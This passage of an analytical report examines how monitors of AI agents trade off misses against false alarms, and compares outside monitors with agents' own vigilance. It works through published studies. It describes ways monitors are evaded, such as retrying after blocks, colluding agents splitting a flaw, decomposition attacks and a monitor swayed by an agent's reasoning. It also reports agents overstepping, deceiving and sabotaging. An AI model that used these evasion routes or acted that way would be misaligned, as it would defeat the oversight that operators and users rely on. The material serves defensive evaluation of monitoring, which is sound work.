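Take auto mode's published error rates of 17% misses and 0.4% false positives. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the expected number of true alarms is 0.83. The monitor also flags 0.4% of the 9,999 harmless actions, which is about 40. Only 0.83 of every 40.83 alarms, or about 2%, are real. The same monitor looks very different where danger is more common:

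| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.83 | 40.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40.0 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 39.6 | 68% |

These are illustrations, since nobody has published how often Claude Code attempts something dangerous, and auto mode's miss rate is itself uncertain.

In the first row, a monitor that caught every attack would raise the share of real alarms only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0083%, or one false alarm in 12,000 harmless actions. Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small office network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. A detector there that caught 70% of intrusions, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, would produce alarms that were real 58% of the time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux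 and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low rate.

Axelsson was mainly worried about the person who receives the alarms. He expected a security officer to learn to ignore them, even when there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments on computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

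### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that a monitor estimates the probability p that an action is dangerous. Letting a dangerous action through costs M, and blocking a harmless one costs F. If a correct block costs nothing, the expected cost of allowing the action is p × M and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If the email assistant is about to pay a $40,000 invoice, and phoning the supplier costs $20 of somebody's time, the threshold is 20/40,020, or 0.05%. For a $200 invoice it is 20/220, or 9%. A single threshold for every action would therefore be too lax for large payments or too strict for small ones.

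Most monitors' scores are not true probabilities. A classifier trained on data in which half the cases are attacks may give a score of 0.9 to actions that are nearly always harmless in real use. Developers can instead measure the two error rates at each threshold and compare the total cost:

expected cost per action = π × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − π) × FPR × F

Auto mode's two stages show how such a comparison works. The first stage alone had 6.6% misses and 8.5% false positives, compared with 17% and 0.4% for both together. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, using only the first stage would prevent an average of 0.104 more misses per 10,000 actions but add about 810 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 810/0.104, or about 7,800, times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes a minute, a miss would have to waste about 130 hours of work. If one action in 100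 is dangerous, the ratio falls to 77, and a miss would have to waste only a little more than an hour.

The hardest number to obtain is π. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that accounting for the damage from missed attacks may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are. Checking a random sample of allowed actions by hand gives only a loose upper limit on π. If none of 1,000 is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and at that rate the break-even ratio would be about 260 instead of 7,800. An organisation should check whether its threshold makes sense across that range. It can also base the threshold on the number of alarms its staff can handle. If one person can investigate 20 alarms a day and the agents take 10,000 actions a day, the false-positive rate can't exceed about 0.2%, and the best threshold catches the most attacks within that limit.

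*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested the effect of telling a language-model monitor how harmful each kind of error is, using four automated code reviewers and 720 proposed code changes. One prompt described accepting a bad change as ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, and gave the resulting threshold (1/11, or about 9%, by the formula above). With that prompt, every reviewer did worse than if it had rejected all the changes. It worked better to ask the reviewer for its risk estimate without mentioning the relative harm of errors, combine that estimate with a second model's score, and have ordinary code apply the threshold.

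### A cheap filter before a careful check

A second check can remove many false alarms without examining every action. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example, scaled here to 1,000 cases, 50 of them real attacks. The first check catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless cases, producing 45 true alarms and 285 false ones. The second check examines only those 330 alarms and confirms 85% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, leaving about 38 and 29. The share of alarms that are real rises from 14% to 57%, but the two checks together miss about seven more attacks than the first alone.

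The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the second repeats the first one's errors, it adds nothing, and *Agentic Security* calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". Auto mode's results suggest that this is too sweeping, since its second stage uses the same model as the first and still overturned about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage raises the share of alarms that are real from 0.1% to 2%. However, many of the first stage's flags may have been easy to overturn, because that stage is instructed to block when in doubt.

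Cost is the other reason to put the cheap check first. In *StepShield* (2026), simple text-matching rules settled 74.2% of an agent's steps, and a language model judged the rest at $0.0003 each. Checking 1,000 steps cost about 8 cents, compared with 30 cents for the language model alone. When the share of misbehaving runs rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps that needed the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, so more attacks would hardly raise the cost. The first check can also be a probe that reads the agent's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a probe followed by a language model performed nearly as well as the language model and cost little more than the probe.

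### Warn, block, stop or ask

| Response | If the alarm is false | If someone is manipulating the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | The agent reads an unnecessary message | The agent may ignore the warning |
| Block the action | The agent has to find another way | The action fails, but the agent may try again |
| Stop the run | The user loses unfinished work | The run can do no further harm |
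| Ask a person | The person loses time and pays less attention next time | The outcome depends on what the person notices |

Some systems choose among more targeted responses. *AgentAntibody* (2026) describes one that can remove a suspicious passage, restrict a single action, revise the agent's plan or ask the user to confirm. If several restrictions apply to the same action, the system combines them without weakening any.

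The threshold has to suit the response, because a false alarm that stops a run does much more harm than one that adds a warning. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) presents DART, a monitor that reads the agent's internal activity. DART normally only reminds the agent to be careful, and its false-alarm budget is 0.10. The researchers set the budget to zero for a comparison in which DART halted the agent instead, because halting at the usual setting prevented far more useful work.

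If a run is stopped at its first alarm, a longer run is more likely to be stopped by mistake. For example, if a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of each other, then a harmless run with 200 checked actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%, chance of being stopped by a false alarm.

Stopping an agent at the first alarm can work well against real attacks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) replayed 240 recorded Claude Code runs that contained planted instructions and treated the monitor's first block as the end of the run. Its monitor, PAA, stopped 88% to 90% of the runs at an action that the planted instructions had caused. The closest competitor, ARGUS, did this in 82% of runs and stopped another 13% at an action it should have allowed. On runs from OpenAI's Codex, PAA's figure fell to 66%, so a monitor needs testing on the agent it will protect.

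### Auto mode's block limits

Auto mode blocks the action but lets the agent continue. The agent receives the refusal in place of a result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic says this makes false alarms "survivable". If each false alarm ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks, but instead the agent usually has to try only once more.

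Anthropic doesn't report how often the second try works, but OpenAI has published figures for Auto-review, the similar system in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't show how many of the seven denied actions were dangerous.

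Under the rule that Anthropic described in March 2026, three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session stopped the model and brought in a person. If no person was available, the software ended the run. Anthropic's later documentation, *permission modes*, keeps both limits, but reaching one now pauses auto mode, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. In an unattended run, the limits no longer stop the agent, which keeps working without carrying out the blocked action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule for Codex, in which three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's current turn.

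False alarms cluster in practice, because an agent whose legitimate action is blocked may well try something similar. If they were independent, they would almost never trigger auto mode's limits. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 checked actions to accumulate 20 false alarms. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

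Letting the agent try again after a block also gives a manipulated agent more chances to do harm. Suppose the classifier misses each dangerous attempt with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. An agent that has to stop at the first block succeeds 17% of the time, but one that can make three attempts succeeds at least once 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), and one that can make 20 attempts does so 98% of the time. The real figures for repeated attempts should be lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt to leak a file will probably block the next.

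The extra attempts matter most for actions such as payments, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Users can't change auto mode's limits, but they can add a rule that always requires a person's approval before a particular kind of action.

### Warning the agent: the negotiation study

A warning interrupts the agent less than a block does, but it helps only if the agent acts on it. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested this with two agents negotiating over a used car. The seller was asking $12,600 for a 2016 Nissan Altima, which a standard price guide valued at up to $12,540. Only the seller knew that the transmission was failing and might cost about $6,000 to replace within months, and it had instructions to conceal this.

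A third agent, running on a small model, acted as a monitor and read the seller's private reasoning and its message to the buyer. If the message hid or contradicted something important, the monitor added an alert and an explanation to the buyer's conversation before the buyer replied. Coffey and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each combination of models.

With Qwen27B as the buyer and the larger Qwen235B as the seller, the buyer left without a deal in about 8% of negotiations without a monitor and 41% with one. Coffey and colleagues give no significance tests, but with 100 runs in each condition, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Average sale prices also tended to fall with a monitor, although many buyers still paid well above a fair price.

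The weakest buyer, Qwen2B, still accepted a deal from the same seller more often than not with the monitor on. When Qwen235B was the buyer, the seller secured a deal that was bad for the buyer in only about 13% of monitored negotiations. The monitor raised fewer alerts for Qwen235B (83, compared with 108 for Qwen2B), so the difference seems to come from how well the buyers used the warnings. Some of Qwen2B's bad deals may have followed no warning, since the 108 alerts did not necessarily cover all 100 negotiations.

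Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the alerts by hand and judged 50 (83.3%) correct. They didn't measure how much concealment the monitor missed. The 83.3% depends on the base rate, because every seller in the study had instructions to hide a defect. Among mostly honest sellers, a larger share of the same monitor's alerts would be false.

Telling the seller about the monitor didn't make the seller more honest. The monitor flagged 109 concealments when the seller had been told about it, compared with 103 when the seller hadn't, although the buyer walked away more often when the seller had been told (56% instead of 41%).

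These buyers received much more specific help than a general warning to be careful, and many still agreed to bad deals. An agent that receives an alarm while being manipulated must weigh it against the manipulator's story, and its judgement may already be failing. For a costly or irreversible action, the alarm should go to software that can pause the action, or to the person the agent works for. Coffey and colleagues didn't test either option. Warning the agent still makes sense when an alarm is too unreliable to justify a block, provided that another check examines the action itself.

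### Asking a person: the study of 1,053 testers

People are an unreliable last line of defence if they have to answer too many questions. The 1,053 professional testers whom Anthropic compared with auto mode worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

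The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Axelsson feared this kind of decline. A permission prompt is in effect an alarm that sounds for almost everything, and a person who has approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely.

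Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want auto mode to win, since it published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this study. A reviewer that refused every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones, so the 89% catch rate is meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate, and the closest available figure is the 0.4% from Anthropic's earlier test on ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, but their habits may not have been unusual, since real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same announcement.

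Users do push back on other questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command does, so this isn't proof that users read plans more carefully, but they clearly don't approve everything by reflex. It makes sense to let automatic checks handle routine actions and to ask a person only about the few with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

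When a person overrides a block, the approval should cover as little as possible. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of one denied action, and the reviewer still checks that retry and can refuse it again. In Claude Code, a user clearing a block must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. To allow a force-push, for example, the user must name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite.

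Anyone who read the commands in Anthropic's study could see they were dangerous. But a person could carefully read the whole approval prompt for a payment based on a forged bank notice and still approve the payment, unless the prompt also showed the account number in the company's own records.

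## Comparing outside monitors with self-monitoring

An organisation can make its agent more suspicious, put a monitor outside it, or do both. Published detection rates rarely help with this choice, because researchers have mostly tested the two kinds of defence on different attacks. For example, Anthropic reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. It also reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. The 83% can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.1%, or multiplied by it, because it concerns agents that overstepped without any attacker.

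### What a fair comparison needs

To compare an email assistant's own vigilance with a monitor that checks the assistant's tool calls, a company has to test both against the same attacks in the same tasks, with several runs of each. Jia and colleagues recommend starting the defences from the same situations and using paired statistics, which measure the difference between them within each situation. Otherwise one defence may seem better only because it was tested in easier situations.

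The assistant and the monitor should also have the same information in at least one version of the test. The assistant reads everything in its context, while a monitor usually reads a selection. If the monitor does better, it may be because it is separate from the assistant's reasoning, or only because it never saw the attacker's story. Testing the monitor once with the full context and once with its usual selection would separate these explanations.

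The information a monitor receives can greatly affect what it flags. In 2026, Claude models attacked real computers during Anthropic's own cybersecurity exercises. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the agent's reasoning, but 1% when it could. No outsider had planted a false story in this case, but the agent's own justifications seem to have persuaded the monitor.

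A detector can always catch more attacks by raising more alarms, so the comparison has to hold the false-positive rate constant. An agent at work either raises an alarm or doesn't, whereas an operator can adjust a monitor's threshold. It therefore makes sense to measure the agent first. If it wrongly warns the user in 3 of 100 harmless tasks, the tester can set the monitor's threshold to flag 3% of them too, and then compare the true-positive rates. (A hundred tasks is on the low side, since the agent's real rate could then be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%.)

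Tests of a detector need harmless cases chosen as carefully as the attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that detectors reading a model's internal activity can pass the standard tests by tracking how far a conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. It recommends including clean runs of the same tasks and harmless texts that look like attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a text scanner, LLM Guard, on attacks mixed with harmless prompts that contained attack-like language. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the scanner caught 0.29% of the attacks, whereas flagging prompts at random would have caught 5%.

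Finally, the tester needs a separate score for the attacks that fool the agent, since those do the harm. This requires a clear definition of being fooled. Gupta and Tembey, for instance, don't count an attack as successful if the model only quotes, translates or warns about the planted text.

It also requires new runs, because selecting attacks by their outcome biases the comparison. If an agent follows each of 100 attacks half the time, whatever its instructions say, about 50 succeed in the first round. If the tester then adds a warning to the agent's instructions and repeats only those 50, about 25 succeed. The warning seems to have halved the success rate, although it had no effect. Repeating the same 50 attacks without the warning would reveal the mistake, because about 25 would succeed then too.

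### The social warden study

Few studies test both defences against the same attacks, and most studies of outside monitors do not test self-monitoring. OpenAI's researchers found that agents trained to report their own misbehaviour outperformed comparable outside monitors, but those agents knew they were misbehaving.

The *Social Warden* project, which appears under the name ERA on a personal research website, is closer to the case of a manipulated agent. One language model, the adversary, tries to talk another, the target, into granting access it should refuse. The scenarios include opening protected files and deciding whether to keep an AI system contained. In some runs a third model, the warden, watches the conversation and privately advises the target. The data cover 2,259 observations from 11 scenarios, several target models and four personality profiles for the target.

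The adversary succeeded about 51% of the time without a warden and about 10% of the time with one. ERA advertises this as a reduction of about 95%, but the success rate fell by (51 − 10)/51, or about 80%. The 95% comes from an odds ratio of 0.053 in ERA's statistical model. Odds compare successes with failures, so the average rates give

odds without a warden = 0.51/0.49 = 1.04

odds with a warden = 0.10/0.90 = 0.11

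odds ratio = 0.11/1.04 ≈ 0.107

ERA's figure is lower, probably because its model estimates the effect within a given scenario. Some scenarios were much harder for the adversary than others, and averaging over them brings an odds ratio closer to 1. Neither ratio is the share of attacks the warden prevented. If the warden had cut successful attacks by 95%, the adversary would have succeeded less than 3% of the time.

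The missing false-positive rate is a more serious problem, because a warden that always advised refusal might have lowered the adversary's success rate even further. ERA ran the same scenarios with legitimate requests but doesn't report how often the target refused them. ERA calls the results preliminary and gives no date, paper or sign of outside review.

The arm without a warden is also a weak test of self-monitoring. ERA gave the targets traits that made them vulnerable, such as compliance or deference to authority, and reports no arm in which the target received a general warning instead of a warden. The study therefore suggests that a warden can help a gullible target, but it doesn't show how much a warden would help a target that was already wary.

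A psychological dossier on the target made no statistically significant difference to the adversary's success (odds ratio 1.19, p = 0.218). Success varied far more between scenarios than between personality profiles, so a test should include many kinds of request, even if that means fewer personalities.

### ORBIT

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared warned agents with outside monitors more directly. ORBIT is a framework for testing groups of agents that work together. In the main experiments, one agent usually directed several others, and the researchers added one of four defences:

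- A *warning* in the agent's own instructions told it to be vigilant.
- A *single-message monitor* judged each message or tool call without seeing anything that came before.
- A *guardian* judged the same material with the agent's full history.
- A *quarantine* passed everything that tools returned through a second model, which summarised it so that the agent never read the original.

The monitor and the guardian both ran on GPT-5 Nano, a small model. They gave each message or action a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and ORBIT blocked any that scored 0.5 or above. Hagag and colleagues designed the warning, the monitor and the guardian so that a tester can either name the expected type of attack or provide only a generic checklist. Naming the attack gives a defence information it might not have in real use, so results for the two versions should be reported separately.

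The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The web requests went to agents running on Qwen3-235B, and the coding agents ran on GPT-5.4.

| Defence | Harmful web requests | One hostile coding agent | Two colluding coding agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36% | 72% | 30% |
| Warning | 7% | 64% | 40% |
| Single-message monitor | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 12% | 34% |
| Quarantine | 9% | 48% | 24% |

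In the middle column, the monitor prevented about five in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the warning had no measurable effect. However, Hagag and colleagues had explicitly instructed the coding agent to plant a security flaw while it fixed a bug, so it wasn't an honest agent that somebody had deceived. Telling an agent to be vigilant can't be expected to work when its other instructions tell it to commit sabotage.

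When users made harmful web requests, by contrast, the warned agents refused about as often as the monitors intervened. The warning may also have interfered less with harmless tasks. Agents completed 94% of harmless web tasks with the warning, the same as with no defence, but 85% with the monitor and 83% with the guardian. With only about 50 harmless tasks, these differences could be due to chance. When the model can already recognise a request as harmful, a reminder may work as well as a second model.

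Neither column covers indirect prompt injection. ORBIT supports such attacks, but Hagag and colleagues tested only harmful requests, hostile agents and collusion. There is therefore still no comparison between a warned agent and a monitor for cases where a stranger's message misleads an honest agent, though that comparison would matter most for an email assistant.

No defence worked against collusion. Each of the two agents contributed a change that looked harmless alone, and the flaw existed only once both changes were in place. The guardian's longer memory didn't help, because the guardian tracked each agent's history separately. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 50 tasks.

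ORBIT also found that the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless coding tasks (28%), although the agents could usually find another way and the share of bugs they fixed didn't fall measurably. Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the wrongful blocks from 27 to 3, but the hostile agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%. All the attacks used fixed templates, so these results probably overstate how well the defences work.

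### Monitors without a self-monitoring arm

Other recent studies compare outside monitors only with one another. For comparison, AlignmentCheck, an earlier monitor in LlamaFirewall (2025), checks an agent's actions against the user's request. It had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo runs.

Pramod and colleagues built a larger test from about 6,200 transcripts. Some contain prompt injections based on AgentDojo, and others contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The table shows the share of harmful transcripts that four monitors caught at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. All four used the same open model, Gemma 4 26B.

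| What the monitor read | What it judged | Decomposition | Injection |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78% | 82% |
| Whole conversation | The intent of all the requests together | 96% | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | The selected evidence | 93% | 99.5% |

The monitor that judged overall intent was the best at detecting decomposition attacks but did little better than chance on injections, with an AUROC of 0.52. It failed on injections because it reacted to the planted text, which also appears in the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues count as harmless. In those transcripts, the agent reads the text but refuses to follow it. The monitor flagged both kinds of transcript, and its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. A monitor that looks at what the agent does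 can distinguish them.

A comparison needs this separation, but the agents in these transcripts were not really fooled, because Pramod and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to continue each run by following the injection or refusing it. All the injections also used the same attack template. The 99.7% therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a planted task once an agent begins it, but is little evidence of how the monitor would handle new kinds of attack. It also doesn't show an advance over AlignmentCheck's 0.930, because the two monitors were tested on different transcripts and harmless cases.

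Raising an alarm at the right time is harder than detecting an attack. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether a monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the attack. The best monitor's first alarm fell within this interval in only half of the decomposition attacks, and most of the badly timed alarms came too early. For injections, where the interval typically spanned two messages, the monitor that judged the current action raised its first alarm within the interval 95% of the time.

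Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, looked for a more efficient way to check actions. Their framework uses simple rules to select suspicious actions, and a language model then audits each one along with the agent's earlier steps. In a separate role, the same model refines the rules and the auditor's instructions based on past mistakes. They tested the framework on recorded workplace tasks, some of which include simulated colleagues who pressure the agent to do something unsafe. The test set had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, from tasks not used for tuning.

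| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Select with untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Select with tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

Tuning clearly improved the selective method. Auditing every action caught even more unsafe runs but also flagged twice as many safe ones, so the table can't show which method would catch more at the same false-positive rate. The tuned method's 5.9% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 4 flagged runs out of 68. On a separate validation set, the tuned method flagged 8 of 33 safe runs, which makes the combined rate about 12%.

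The catch rates also need correcting, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as detections. The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has safeguards that sometimes made it refuse to process a transcript with harmful content. Without those refusals, the tuned method's confirmed catch rate is 55.6%, though some of the refused runs might have led to a detection later. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a reasonable precaution, but a refusal doesn't show that the auditor understood the attack.

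In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Sultan Zavrak tried to detect attacks without having a language model judge each session. His detectors convert the text of tool calls and responses into numbers that represent its meaning, then classify the whole session. Because they run only after the session ends, they can support an investigation but can't block an action.

XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, caught 92.7% of attacked sessions in the RAS-Eval dataset, with a false-positive rate of 7.1%. It clearly outperformed more elaborate neural networks that also modelled the connections between calls. The network with the highest AUROC caught 76.9%, with a false-positive rate of 10.7%. On ATBench, a dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost caught 64.3%, with a false-positive rate of 27.4%. The RAS-Eval result may be too favourable,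 because all the attacked sessions came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector could have partly learned to recognise that model's style.

Such detectors can score well largely because they are familiar with the tasks. When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, a neural network that saw only tool names and other surface details had an AUROC of 0.898. On unfamiliar tasks, this fell to 0.640. For a version that read the text, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.891. Zavrak separated the training and test data by task but not by type of attack, so even the lower figures don't show how well the detectors would handle a new type.

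One of the neural networks caught about 21 of the 57 attacks (37%) that changed only the input to a tool call, such as a file path. It caught 87% of the attacks that changed both the input and the response. The first result is particularly relevant to the forged bank notice, because a payment to the wrong account also changes one detail of an otherwise ordinary call.

Monitors that read text can also be misled. Red-teaming by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether these monitors would flag an agent that deliberately pursues a harmful goal, which is a different problem from detecting that somebody has manipulated an honest agent.

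### What each defence catches, misses and costs

| | Self-monitoring | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Requests that the model recognises as harmful, and suspicious details that only the agent reads | Harmful actions, including some that the agent believes are legitimate |
| Misses | Stories that the agent believes, and attacks that it notices but follows | Harm spread over innocent-looking actions, and wrong details that it has no record to check against |
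| False alarms | Refusals of legitimate work, which studies seldom measure | Blocked actions, and alarms about attacks that the agent has already refused |
| Cost | An extra instruction or additional training | Extra computation, some delay, and staff time for tuning and alarms |

How much the two columns differ depends on what the monitor reads. An outside monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning can catch only what the agent reveals there. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) pooled the verdicts of five such monitors on cases where a cue had changed a model's answer. In two settings, they detected 88% and 62% of these cases when the cue was explicit, but 27% and 21% when it was implicit. Self-monitoring in a fresh conversation, by contrast, gains some of an outside monitor's distance because it avoids the leniency models show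 towards their own actions.

The resources an outside monitor requires also depend on the access it needs. Jia and colleagues note that a monitor of the agent's reasoning needs only the text, while a detector that reads internal activity needs training data from the same agent. A third method runs the agent ahead to see what it would do. This requires repeated sampling, as well as a sealed test environment if the run involves several tool calls.

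### Whether using both adds protection

Separate detection rates for a vigilant agent and a monitor don't show how much each adds to the other, because both may miss the same attacks. The tester has to count the attacks that only the monitor catches and those that only the agent catches.

The most direct evidence for adding a monitor comes from Trajectory Labs' coding tests, in which OpenAI's Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the injections that the model itself had failed to resist. That result doesn't show how much a warning adds when a monitor is already in place.

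ORBIT gives some reason to doubt that adding the warning to the monitor would stop many more attacks. The monitor reduced every kind of attack that the warning reduced, and it also stopped most of the hostile agent's attacks, which the warning did not. The two could still catch different individual attacks, but Hagag and colleagues report results for only one defence at a time. They tentatively recommend combining layers that have different blind spots.

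In individual cases, an agent has noticed something its monitor missed. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which the monitor, auto mode, allowed a command that started a malicious program. Claude then detected the compromise and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude tried to stop the task in some of its cybersecurity incidents. Because a monitor can block an agent's correct response, an alarm from the agent should go directly to a person or to software that can isolate the machine, without needing the monitor's permission.

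Outside software could also help the agent's own judgement. Jia and colleagues found that agents often remain undecided for part of their reasoning, and suggest that a defence could restate the user's task or point out a conflict before the agent decides. This would combine the two approaches and intervene earlier than a check on the finished action, but they haven't tested it.

Using both defences can produce more alarms without preventing more harm. In another of Pramod and colleagues' tests, the agent refused to take the first harmful action. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations with most models. An operator may learn from such alarms that somebody is attempting an attack, but should record them separately from attacks that the agent was about to carry out.

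The rule for combining the alarms also matters. If either alarm can stop an action, an agent that wrongly objects to 3% of harmless tasks and a monitor that wrongly flags another 2% will together interrupt about 5%. Requiring both to agree would remove most of those interruptions, but it would also let through every attack the agent missed.
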